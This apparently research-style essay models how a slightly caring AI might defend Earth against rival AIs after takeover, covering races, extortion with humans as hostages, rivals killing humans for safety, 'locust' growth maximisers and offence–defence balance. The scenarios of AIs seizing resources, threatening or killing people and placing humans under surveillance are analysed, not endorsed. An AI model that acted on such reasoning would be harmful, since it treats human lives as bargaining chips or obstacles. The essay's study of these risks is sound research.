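Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it holds a much larger share of the planets' matter. Its mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg, which is 0.22 per cent of the eight planets' total of 2.67 × 10²⁷ kg. Jupiter and Saturn hold more than nine-tenths of that total. The four rocky planets add up to only 1.18 × 10²⁵ kg, and Earth is half of that, so its share of the rock is about a billion times its share of the sunlight.

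Which share matters depends on what the rival is short of. If it runs on sunlight and wants as much energy as possible, Earth matters little, because the limit is light and collectors need little material. Mercury has less than 3 per cent of the rocky planets' mass, yet spread evenly over a sphere at its own distance from the Sun, it would supply nearly 8 kg for every square metre. A rival could therefore catch all the Sun's light without digging up Earth. If it wanted bulk matter of any kind, the 0.2 per cent would be the better guide, though even that is too high if the rival wants hydrogen for fusion fuel, since Earth has little of it. Half is the right figure for a rival that wants rock and metal for something other than collectors, such as shielding or a great many more computers.

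The deterrence condition becomes very hard to meet for that last rival. A defence worth V/θ is enough to make an attack not worthwhile, but a caring AI builds it only if it is willing to give up at least 2V/θ. If θ = 1 and rock is the scarce good, the defence would have to be worth half the rock in the four planets, and the caring AI would have to be willing to give up the equivalent of all of it.

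A rival would probably not begin with Earth, though, because Earth's gravity means that removing its rock takes a lot of energy. If both planets were uniform spheres, taking Earth apart would use an average of 38 megajoules per kilogram, and taking Mercury apart about 5.5. The Moon and the asteroids would take even less. But this protects Earth only while energy is scarce. Dismantling Earth would take about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a week. A rival that could collect that much energy might also be able to draw material out of the Sun, which contains several thousand Earth masses of elements heavier than helium. Earth would then be a tiny part of the supply again.

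Earth may be worth more to a rival for the industry located there than for its sunlight or rock. Nearly all power stations, mines and chip factories are on Earth, along with the ports and cables that connect them. A rival that seized the planet today would control nearly all existing industry, but it would gain much less if it seized Earth after most industry had moved into space.

### A prize that shrinks

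Suppose the rival's prize for a successful attack is at first a tenth of all wealth, and stays the same size while all other wealth keeps doubling. The caring AI owns half of all wealth throughout, and θ is 1.

| Prize, as a share of all wealth | Time taken with yearly doublings | Time taken with monthly doublings | Defence that keeps the rival away, as a share of the caring AI's holding | Willingness to pay needed, as a share of the holding |
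|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | start | start | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
| A thousandth | 7 years | 7 months | 0.2 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| A millionth | 17 years | 17 months | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Earth's share of sunlight) | 28 years | 28 months | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

If θ is 1/1000, the last two columns are a thousand times larger. At the start, the defence would then take 200 times what the caring AI owns. When the prize has shrunk to a thousandth, the defence would still take twice what the AI owns.

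Protection therefore takes the largest share of the caring AI's resources when it has the least. If it is willing to give up a millionth of its holding, it can make Earth completely safe only after that holding has doubled about 19 times. At the start, giving up a millionth gives Earth about a 2.5 in a million chance of surviving. Growth helps only if the amount the AI is willing to give up grows with its holding. If that amount is fixed, and what a rival would gain by taking Earth stays the same in absolute terms, a defence the AI can't justify at the start will never become worthwhile.

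The early figures overstate, in one respect, the extra resources the caring AI would need to protect people. While everything is on Earth, the AI's own factories are there too, and it would defend them even if it didn't care about people. Missile defences around a power station may also cover the town beside it. But the AI would place those defences to protect its factories, and it could win a war over them and still lose the farmland and climate that people need.

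### A month's wait in a race

An early gain can also be worth more than the things seized, because industry compounds. An AI that gets slightly ahead at the start may keep the same proportional lead in everything it reaches later. That is why Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, ranks conflict between AIs as the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. He also thinks that industry wrecking the climate is a more plausible and more important way for people to die than a Dyson swarm. If so, the greatest danger comes early, while the industry is still on Earth.

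If two equal AIs have industries that double every month, and one stops growing for a month so that Earth stays fit for people, its rival will be twice its size when it starts again. The rival will stay twice as large as both keep doubling. Once they have divided everything within reach, the AI that waited will have a third of the total instead of half, so it loses a sixth of everything. If a month's delay reduces the total by about one part in 120 billion, as estimated earlier, that loss is 20 billion times as large as the reduction.

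For a wait of length w and a doubling time of T, the share left to the AI that waits is

1 / (1 + 2^(w/T))

If the AI waits a short time w, it loses about 0.35 × w/T of what it would otherwise have had. When T is a month, it can wait about eight milliseconds if it is willing to lose a billionth, or about eight seconds if it is willing to lose a millionth. An AI with no rivals could wait ten years and lose only a billionth.

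This loss comes from restraint, but almost all of it exists only because there is a rival. If the rival's industry goes on heating the planet, people lose their climate anyway, and the caring AI has given up a sixth of everything without helping them. For its restraint to help them, it also has to stop the rival. The rival has a lot to gain by refusing to stop, since breaking away while the caring AI holds back raises its share from a half to two-thirds, which makes V a sixth of everything. With θ = 1, deterring the rival would take a third of the caring AI's eventual holding, and it would do so only if it were willing to give up two-thirds.

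If both AIs wait, each still gets half and loses only one part in 120 billion. So nearly all of the potential loss depends on whether they can hold each other to an agreement. Greenblatt's exception for racing AIs, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, applies only if they can't coordinate and if any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by sparing humans. The two-AI example meets both conditions, though a much shorter delay might not meet the second. Greenblatt gives a combined chance of about 20 per cent to this exception, impatient AIs, and AIs that care slightly but never get around to acting on it. He doesn't say how much of that comes from races.

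It is hard to know whether AIs would do better than governments at agreeing to wait. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is pessimistic about governments. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) argues that if the United States gave up fully automated industry and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from building it, and the temptation would never fade. Two AIs that could inspect each other's factories, or even code, might find an agreement easier to enforce, but twenty AIs, some of them hidden, would face a problem closer to the one Binder describes for governments.

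### If one AI wins quickly

Soares, who doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. Elsewhere in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter who expects very fast progress put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80 per cent, and could easily imagine just one. If there were several, he expected them to fight and eventually settle, much as the colonial powers fought each other while taking other people's land.

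Steady growth doesn't by itself produce a single winner. In the two-AI example, the lead stays at two to one for ever. A six-month lead would be 64 to one, which might decide a war, but the laggard would still grow as fast as the leader. The ratio increases only if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, studies this kind of growth and considers how one country might come to control more than 99 per cent of the world's output.

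Suppose we change the example slightly, so that the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. The AI that waits a month is one doubling behind when it starts. Four months into the race, its rival has doubled seven times and the AI that waited has doubled four times, so the rival is eight times as large. Half a month later, the rival is about 30 times as large. Growth can't continue like this for long, since the doublings would become infinitely fast after five months, but by then the AI could have lost nearly everything by waiting a month.

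If Soares is right, the dangerous period is short, but restraint during it is even riskier. A caring AI that wins the race has no rivals left and can keep humans alive with very few of its resources. Until it wins, every pause to protect them makes it more likely that an AI that gives them no weight will win instead. It might reasonably decide to race first and repair the damage later, but that would save people only if they survived the race.

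### How fast industry could grow

How much is lost by waiting a month depends on how quickly output doubles, and Binder has made the most detailed public estimates of that doubling time. He assumes AI that can do the cognitive work humans do and robots that it can operate. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, he calculates how fast these industries together could grow if they reinvested everything they made. He finds that output could double about once a year without further new technology.

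His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the full calculation. It accounts for the cost of robots and computers, for poorer ores and for construction time, and estimates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, or about 1.2 to 2.2 years if some of the output is consumed.

The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too few machines that make other machines. Machinery is 1.1 per cent of American output, and would be about 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy production could double within about four years of full automation, but not within two. In a typical case, with half of output reinvested and new plant taking half a year to build, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

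Those figures are based on present methods of production, which suit an economy with human workers and slow growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out offices, chooses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less machinery. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. A commenter on that post had earlier estimated about five weeks in a cruder analysis of a machine shop that copies itself. Most of his gain came from building everything at a fifth of the size, since many industrial processes run faster when they are smaller.

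With decades of engineering progress, energy production could grow much faster. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a design for very thin solar panels that need to last only a year. In about ten days, the panels would generate as much energy as it took to make them, their storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines. Once factories and transport are included, the energy supply could double every ten days to a month. This limit is for the energy industry alone, and computer chips and robots have longer supply chains, which may hold back the rest of the economy.

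The monthly doubling in the race example is therefore fast, but within the range that Binder considers possible with advanced technology. If the doubling time were a year, the AI that waited a month would end up with 48.6 per cent of the total. With a doubling time of six months it would have 47 per cent, and with ten days only 11. But faster growth might also shorten the wait. Christiano guessed that sparing humans would take about a month, but added that people who expect much faster progress should think in hours or days. The AI's final share depends on how many doublings it misses. If the doubling time is ten days and the delay is three, it ends up with about 45 per cent.

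Even at the slowest of these growth rates, the loss is far larger than a billionth. An AI that doubles once a year and loses a month gives up nearly 3 per cent of its eventual holding. Slower growth makes the loss from restraint much smaller, but it is still far larger than it would be for an AI without rivals.

Unlike a one-off pause, guarding Earth may take resources the whole time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equal countries that could each grow at 80 per cent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A caring AI that diverts output to defence falls behind in the same way. Humanity now uses some 18 terawatts of power, and reaching the whole output of the Sun would take about 44 doublings. Suppose a caring AI starts level with its rival but puts one per cent of its output into guarding Earth throughout,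 and so grows one per cent more slowly. When the rival has completed the 44 doublings, the caring AI will be 0.44 of a doubling behind and have 42 per cent of the total instead of half. For small diversions, the fraction of its half that it loses is about fifteen times the fraction of output it diverts.

### How long the danger lasts

Before Earth becomes a minor prize, industry has to outgrow the planet and then become much larger in space than on the ground.

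*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that covering all of Earth's land with solar panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's power use. Reaching that level would take about 13 years from full automation with present methods and the slow start, or eight or nine months with monthly doublings. People would be in trouble well before then, because panels would cover a sixth of the land, much of which could be farmland, two and a half doublings earlier. Shortages might slow the growth. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at about 100 terawatts and tin at about 1,000, although the panels could do without caesium and seawater could supply iodine. Waste heat would limit industry that ran on nuclear power instead. At about a hundred times today's power use, a little under seven doublings away, that heat would warm the planet by about 1 K directly,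 and by roughly 3 K in total after feedbacks such as extra water vapour.

Once Earth was full, its factories could send everything they made into space. Getting a kilogram off Earth for good takes at least 63 megajoules, which is of the same order as the energy needed to make a kilogram of many metals, so energy alone wouldn't prevent the move. If launching went smoothly, industry in space could match Earth's within about one more doubling. Twenty more doublings would reduce Earth's share of industry to a millionth. Counting the earlier growth on Earth, the total is about thirty doublings, which would take about two and a half years at one a month, or roughly 35 years with present methods.

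By then, seizing Earth would help a rival very little in a race. If the rival already had a thousand times Earth's industry and doubled it every month, taking the planet would put it about an hour ahead. With a million times Earth's industry, it would gain about four seconds. A caring AI would still have to ensure that an attack set the rival back by more than those four seconds, but it could do so with a few millionths of its resources if defence was as effective as attack.

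The estimates for space are much weaker than those for Earth. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that almost nobody has worked out how long a Dyson swarm would take to build, even assuming a given level of AI ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, could think of only one public analysis of that general kind, Binder's work on solar power, and it concerns panels on the ground. Armstrong and Sandberg didn't base their 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury on the factories and robots that Binder describes. Growth in space might be slower because every part has to travel so far, or faster because sunlight near the Sun is strong and there is no night. AIs could also move heavy industry into space before they fill Earth, in which case Earth's share of all wealth would begin to fall sooner.

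*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by the research group Forethought, suggests delaying the large-scale use of space resources, partly because they could give one country or company a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight on Earth. Whoever took them first could outgrow everyone else without a fight. That is a reasonable worry, but a ban on using space that left industry on Earth free to grow would keep AIs competing for the land, water and air that people need, and V would stay high for longer. The essay also suggests limits on new power stations and chips, which would reduce this risk.

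V could also rise again much later. Once collectors catch all the Sun's light, more rock won't bring in more energy, but a rival might still want it for building. If AIs had by then used up Mercury, Venus and Mars, Earth would hold most of the rock left near the Sun. A caring AI would be far richer than at the start, and the rival could look for material in the Sun or around other stars. But a rival that didn't want to wait for material from another star might still want Earth.

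## Rivals that want leverage, safety or growth at any price

A rival AI that wants Earth's sunlight, rock or factories won't put more resources into taking them than they are worth to it, so the defence that deters it doesn't have to grow with its strength. But a rival might also attack people to extort the AI that cares about them, or because it fears they will build a competitor. It might want growth so badly that losses don't discourage it, or it might ruin Earth without meaning any harm.

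### Humans as hostages

Suppose a rival has no use for Earth but knows that a caring AI would give up as much as C to keep humans safe. Once the rival is able to kill the humans, it can demand up to C in exchange for leaving them alone. If it demanded more, the caring AI would rather lose the humans. The prize value V, which used to be the worth of the sunlight or the metals, can therefore rise to C.

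A caring AI pays for complete deterrence only if C is at least 2V/θ. When V equals C, the two cancel, and the condition becomes

θ ≥ 2

How much the AI cares no longer matters. If one unit of defence offsets at least two units of attack, the AI will build a defence that deters the extorter. Otherwise it spends θC/4, and the defence holds with probability θ/2. For θ = 1, the table shows the results for a caring AI that holds half the Sun's output.

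| Willingness to pay, as a share of the holding | Largest ransom, compared with the value of Earth's sunlight | Against a rival that wants the sunlight | Against a rival that wants a ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 1.1 times | defence holds 56 per cent of the time | defence holds 50 per cent of the time |
| A millionth | 1,100 times | rival stays away | defence holds 50 per cent of the time |
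| A thousandth | 1.1 million times | rival stays away | defence holds 50 per cent of the time |

An AI that cares more spends more on defence, but it also makes humans more valuable as hostages, and the two effects cancel out.

If the defence fails, the caring AI can still save the humans by paying the ransom, if the rival keeps its word. The AI loses C whether it pays the full ransom or lets the humans die, so at θ = 1 it expects to lose three-quarters of C, including what it spends on defence.

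A smaller demand wouldn't change the condition. If the rival asks for half of C, it gains half as much, but the caring AI also loses half as much by paying, so full deterrence still needs θ to be at least 2. The condition is easier to meet if the payment is worth less to the rival than to the caring AI. If the rival could use only a tenth of what it received, θ would need to be only 0.2. A caring AI might therefore be safer holding its wealth in forms that nobody else can use.

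Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes the same problem with two people. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People who would never make such threats could lose most of what they own this way, even if nobody carries out a threat.

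If a caring AI values humans in general, and not only the people now on Earth, a rival could create humans in its own territory and threaten them there, just as Alice can breed her own animals instead of stealing Bob's. Shielding Earth wouldn't prevent this. Forethought also doubts that AIs or people with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or that such a system would last. There is little public research on this, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

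### A small ransom, or none at all

An AI that cares only slightly about humans will give up only a little to protect them. If its limit is a billionth of its holding, that is equivalent to $170 from Bernard Arnault's fortune. A rival might not bother to seek that amount, especially if trying could start a war. But Earth's sunlight is worth only $77 on the same scale, so a rival that would bother to take the sunlight might also bother to ask for the $170.

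The caring AI's own losses are also limited, because it would never choose to spend more than C on defence and ransom combined. If it is willing to give up a millionth of its wealth, it keeps the rest. Extortion can therefore make humans hard to protect without ruining the AI that cares about them.

The caring AI could also refuse to pay. Let p be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that it would give in to a demand for C. The prize is then pC instead of C, and the condition for full deterrence becomes

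θ ≥ 2p

If the rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of payment, θ only has to be 0.1. If attack is a thousand times as effective as defence, the rival must put the chance at no more than one in 2,000. Refusing to pay can remove the value that hostages add to the prize, but it can't reduce the prize below what Earth itself is worth to the rival.

Economists have studied such policies for governments that face kidnappers. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988), Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler used game theory to ask when a government would want to commit in advance never to negotiate, and how much it should spend on making hostage-taking fail. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) lists what the policy needs to work. The terrorists must believe the pledge, everyone must have all the relevant information, and the terrorists must gain only from successful negotiations. The government must also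 spend enough on security to prevent all hostage-taking. That last requirement assumes away much of the problem, since a caring AI that could keep rivals from ever taking humans hostage would hardly need a policy on ransoms.

Governments' experience with refusing to pay kidnappers is discouraging. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reviews more than four decades of American refusals to pay terrorists. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, compared governments in the early 1970s and found little connection between their negotiating policies and whether more kidnappings followed. Some kidnappers don't know about the policy, and others don't believe it. They had reason to doubt it in the 1980s, when the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. Jenkins concludes that what happens to the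 kidnappers matters most, and that kidnappings decline where the authorities catch them and break up their groups.

A superintelligent rival would probably know about the policy, so the main difficulty would be getting it to believe the pledge. *Terrorism and game theory* points out that a government may regret its pledge when terrorists seize somebody important enough. For an AI that cares about humans, the most important hostage would be all of humanity. A government that lets one hostage die can hope that its firmness will protect its other citizens, but if an AI refused to give in and the whole species died, no humans would be left for its reputation to protect. The AI would have a stronger reason to hold firm if a rival could reach only a few people at a time, or if the AI had other things that a rival might threaten.

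AIs might be able to bind themselves more firmly than governments can, for instance by letting others inspect the code that will make the decision, but a rival could use the same tools. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments may also allow credible threats. If the caring AI binds itself to refuse the rival's demands, and the rival has already bound itself to kill the humans if refused, neither can back down and the humans die.

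Hostages can be useful even if nobody pays a ransom. The groups that held Americans in Lebanon also used them as protection against American retaliation. A rival holding people could deter the caring AI from striking it over an unrelated dispute. The caring AI would hold back unless the strike was worth more than C to it, so here too, the more it cares, the more the hostages are worth to the rival.

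### Giving threats a harmless target

A caring AI could make a failed negotiation less dangerous by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives an extorter something harmless to threaten. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as equally bad. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business doesn't suffer.

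Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. Simply instructing the model worked much less well than retraining it or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step version, the model uses separate prompts to check for a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and decide how to respond to the rewritten version. The model therefore makes its decision without knowing that the real threat is harmless. This version also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

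For humanity, the difficulty would be finding a substitute target that is as hard to attack as people are. If the caring AI minded just as much about a rival burning some of the rival's own fuel, the rival could extort it without getting past any defences. The substitute would have to be something like an empty habitat, guarded as well as the inhabited ones. The ransom and the defence needed to deter an attempt would still be as large as before. A rival would also have to believe that the caring AI really minded losing an empty habitat, and have some reason to threaten the habitat instead of the people. The caring AI could provide that reason by giving in slightly less often to threats against people, but that would be dangerous if a rival didn't understand the arrangement.

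### Humans as a danger to the rival

A rival might also kill people to stop them from building another superintelligence, the danger Soares raised in *But why would the AI kill us?*. If its neighbour is a caring AI, the rival has a further reason to kill people, because they might help that neighbour win.

Let W be what the rival owns, and let q be how much the existence of humans adds to its chance of losing it all. Killing them is then worth

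V = qW

If the rival holds half the Sun's output and humans add one in a billion to its risk of losing it, removing that risk is worth about as much to the rival as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If humans add one in a thousand, it is worth about a million times as much. This value doubles when the rival's wealth doubles, even if nothing about Earth changes. Protecting humans can therefore take more resources as the rival grows, even if the rival carefully weighs gains against losses.

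Growth should also make humans less dangerous to a rival, though. If Christiano is right that making them almost harmless would take much less than a trillionth of its resources, killing them instead would save it no more than that. If the rival held half the Sun's output, a trillionth of that would be about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Humans also matter less as potential inventors once AIs do the research, because the caring AI could build a new competitor much faster than they could.

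The option that takes fewer resources requires the rival to know what people are doing, but the rival can't send inspectors if a caring AI keeps it off Earth. The caring AI could instead monitor humans itself and let the rival check the results, which would reduce V without adding weapons. People would then live under surveillance, partly to reassure an AI that doesn't care whether they survive.

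The danger is greatest early, when people still run power stations, armies and laboratories. Suppose the two AIs are evenly matched and human help would raise the caring AI's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. The rival then has a tenth of everything to gain by removing the humans. But the caring AI would lose that tenth too, so it has a selfish reason to defend them in addition to its concern. It will pay for full deterrence if C + V is at least 2V/θ, or

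C ≥ (2/θ − 1)V

At θ = 1, the AI must care enough about humans to give up 20 per cent of its holding for them, compared with 40 per cent if they were no use to it. At θ = 2, it would defend them fully even if it didn't care about them. Useful allies attract more attacks but also get better protection, at least until machines can do their work.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if industrial growth doesn't wipe humans out, AIs taking or securing power would kill around a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He notes that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while. His figures cover takeovers in general, so they give only a rough idea of how often an AI would attack humans while another AI defended them.

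### Rivals that only want to expand

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word "locusts" for systems whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a system would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Most imagined AIs instead want resources for some further purpose. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, gathers matter to make paperclips.

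Locusts are a problem for what Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the idea that an AI with good values can compete by copying whatever its rivals do to gain power, then using that power differently at the end. An AI that cares about people could build the same factories as a paperclip maximiser and grow as quickly. The two could also agree not to waste galaxies in a race, since both want something left to use. But an AI that wants to use the galaxy can't copy a locust that burns it, and the locust has no reason to agree to stop.

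Deterrence fails if the rival doesn't regard what it spends as a loss. Suppose a locust sends everything it can spare, an amount B, whatever the odds. To give Earth a chance P of surviving, the caring AI then needs a defence of

d = (B/θ) × P / (1 − P)

This formula depends on the locust's strength but not on the value of Earth. If the locust spends a hundredth of the Sun's output on the attack and θ is 1, the caring AI has to match it to give Earth an even chance. For an AI with half the Sun's output, that is 2 per cent of what it has. A 90 per cent chance would take 18 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance would take nearly twice what it has. It could deter a rival that wanted only the sunlight, and weighed its losses against its gains, with less than a billionth of what it has. If the locust became ten times as strong, each of the shares needed against it would be ten times as large.

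Slight concern for humans therefore gives them very little protection against such a rival. The first unit of defence adds θ/B to Earth's chance of surviving, and the caring AI values that at θC/B. If B is larger than θC, even the first unit isn't worth providing. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its wealth for humans would leave them undefended against the locust in this example, unless it was already fighting the locust to save itself.

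The caring AI would probably be fighting a locust AI anyway, to protect everything else it owns. Paperclip maximisers and other indifferent AIs would have the same reason to resist, and people might survive because they lived in territory that one of these AIs was defending for itself. That protection would last only as long as their part of the territory was worth holding.

A system that wants growth can sometimes be deterred. If it wants to expand as fast as it can, an attack that uses up more than it captures slows it down, so it should go somewhere easier. As long as easier targets remained, deterrence would work on it as it does on any other rival that weighs losses against gains. Paying it would be riskier, because it would put the money into growing and might come back stronger. Only a rival that enjoys fighting or consumption for its own sake, or has no other use for its resources,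 can't be deterred.

Companies that select for ambition may get AIs that want a great deal and seek growth. Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Carlsmith adds that competition could gradually favour systems that value power for its own sake over those that value it as a means. But an AI that wants a great deal usually wants it for something, so it is possible to bargain with it. AIs that can copy their goals exactly also vary less than animals do, which leaves less for selection to act on.

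A small growth advantage would matter very little within the Solar System. Suppose a locust starts with a thousandth of the caring AI's resources and doubles 1 per cent more often. It starts ten doublings behind and gains a hundredth of a doubling each time the caring AI doubles, so it needs about a thousand of the caring AI's doublings to catch up. Growing from humanity's present power use to the whole output of the Sun takes only 44 doublings. A locust is therefore more worrying for the distant future among the galaxies than for Earth's first century with superintelligence, unless it starts large or grows much faster than everyone else.

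That makes early action unusually valuable. A caring AI can easily defeat a locust a thousandth of its size, but may be unable to defeat one that has grown as large as itself. The safest course might be to stop anyone from creating a locust, or to limit how fast new AIs can grow. Carlsmith takes such controls seriously but finds them frightening, because whoever enforced them could also use them to crush harmless newcomers.

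### Damage nobody intends

A rival could also wreck Earth as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Its solar collectors might block the daylight, or its factories might heat the planet until people couldn't live there. Because it would have no wish to hurt anyone, it might accept a limit that was easy to follow. For the caring AI, protecting humans from such a rival would be more like enforcing pollution rules than winning a war.

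As with retaliation for an attack, the rival complies if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the caring AI catches it, is at least as large as its gain from ignoring the limit. Late in industrial growth, the rival might gain 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output by filling the gap that lets light through to Earth. If the caring AI catches nine violations in ten, a penalty of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output is enough. Violations should be easy to detect, because a swarm big enough to darken Earth takes years to build and is hard to hide.

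Limits on waste heat are harder to enforce. If ten AIs share the planet and each produces a tenth of the heat it can safely absorb, any one of them can go slightly over without doing much harm, but if all ten do, they can ruin the climate. The caring AI would need to set a quota for each and measure which ones exceeded it. Heat limits also matter most during an early race, when the gain from breaking them could be a sixth of everything instead of a billionth of the sunlight. It would be hard for the caring AI to impose a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain on an equally powerful rival.

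The caring AI could try to cancel the heat instead. If factories added heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, a sunshade in space could block roughly 1 per cent of the light and keep the average temperature about where it was. But fewer than seven doublings later, the factories would produce as much heat as all the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the shade would have to leave the planet dark. If industry doubled every month, the caring AI would have about half a year to get the others to agree.

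### What each motive does to the price

Sorting rivals by motive shows which quantity a caring AI has to watch.

| What the rival wants | What the cost of protection follows |
|---|---|
| Earth's light, rock or factories | the prize |
| A ransom | the caring AI's own willingness to pay |
| Safety from humans | the prize, which grows with the rival's wealth and shrinks as humans become less dangerous to it |
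| Growth, whatever the losses | the rival's strength |
| Nothing from Earth, but its industry does damage | the prize, meaning what the rival saves by ignoring limits |

A single rival may have several of these motives, and some of them conflict. A rival that wants both the sunlight and safety from humans can get both by killing everyone. But if it hopes for a ransom, it has to keep people alive and give up whatever it would have gained from their deaths. Humans whom a caring AI valued highly might therefore be more likely to be held captive than killed, for as long as the rival expected a ransom.

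## Whether Earth can be defended more cheaply than it can be attacked

The amount of defence needed to stop a rival AI, whatever its reason for attacking Earth, depends on θ, the number of units of attack that one unit of defence offsets. The earlier values of 1 and 1/1000 were only examples. The actual value would depend on the weapons, the target and how much both sides had already spent.

### Why θ isn't one number

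Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence–defence balance, but they use the phrase in several ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that it can refer to how much damage attacks do, how vulnerable a target is, or how much effort each side needs. Some writers treat heavy spending on defence as a sign that attackers have the advantage. The paper concludes that a single verdict on which side the balance favours is probably not very useful. For Earth, it is enough to use the phrase narrowly, to mean the resources a caring AI needs to offset a given amount used by a rival.

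Garfinkel and Dafoe measure almost the same thing. They divide the defender's spending by the least an attacker could spend to reach a chosen level of success. If that level is an even chance of winning, the simple ratio formula used so far gives 1/θ, however much the two sides spend. In many real conflicts, the ratio would change as spending grew. Half a border wall gives little protection because attackers can go around it, so the second half adds much more than the first. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the expense, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940.

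### Soldiers along a border

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of N points along the defender's line. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its D troops evenly and has D/N at each point. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. Because defenders fight from cover, the attacker needs more than B times as many troops as they have at a point to break through there. Neither side can usefully crowd more than M troops into one point. At each point it attacks, the number of attackers who get through is

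(troops attacking that point) − B × D/N

or zero if that is negative.

Equal growth in both sides' forces favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose there are ten points, B is 2 and M is one unit of troops. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, meets a tenth of a unit, and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units each, 1.2 gets through. With four each, 0.8 gets through, and with five each, nothing does, because the half unit defending each point can stop the most troops the attacker can fit there.

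In the same model, until the defender has NM/B units, an attack gets through if it is larger than BD/N. Each unit of defence therefore offsets only B/N units of attack, which is a fifth of a unit in the example, so better cover raises θ and more places to attack lower it. Once the defender has NM/B units, no attack of any size gets through. A planet is exposed on every side, so N would be large. With 2,000 places to guard and B still 2, θ would be 1/1000 until the caring AI could hold all of them. After that, Earth would be safe however rich the rival was.

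That encouraging result depends on the crowding limit, M. Soldiers have such a limit because they get in each other's way, but any number of lasers can heat the same spot. A richer rival with such weapons can always concentrate more force at one point, so no fixed level of defense will always be enough.

### Flaws in software

The other model concerns *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. A system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. For efforts A and D of no more than N, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

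A × (N − D)/N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. That rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

The average is misleading for a target that a single break-in could ruin. The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is 90 per cent when each side has found one flaw, 99.6 per cent when each has found five, and 90 per cent when each has found nine. It falls to zero only when each has found them all. A caring AI whose interceptors and sensors run on software would therefore get most of the benefit of searching for flaws at the very end of the search.

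The model treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, but AIs that search in similar ways might find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. A defender that keeps rewriting its software to deal with a rival's new weapons might keep adding flaws and never finish fixing them, so a simple shield that rarely changes could be safer than a complex one.

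### Missiles and swarms

Garfinkel and Dafoe find that growth eventually favours defence if four things are true. Full coverage of a point has to stop attacks there, and the defender has to be able to cover every point in the end. Before then, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps, and stopping it everywhere must defeat the attack as a whole. They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors packed closely enough to form a wall would hit one another. In the model they use, A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the target with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

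Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their forces, the number of hits doubles.

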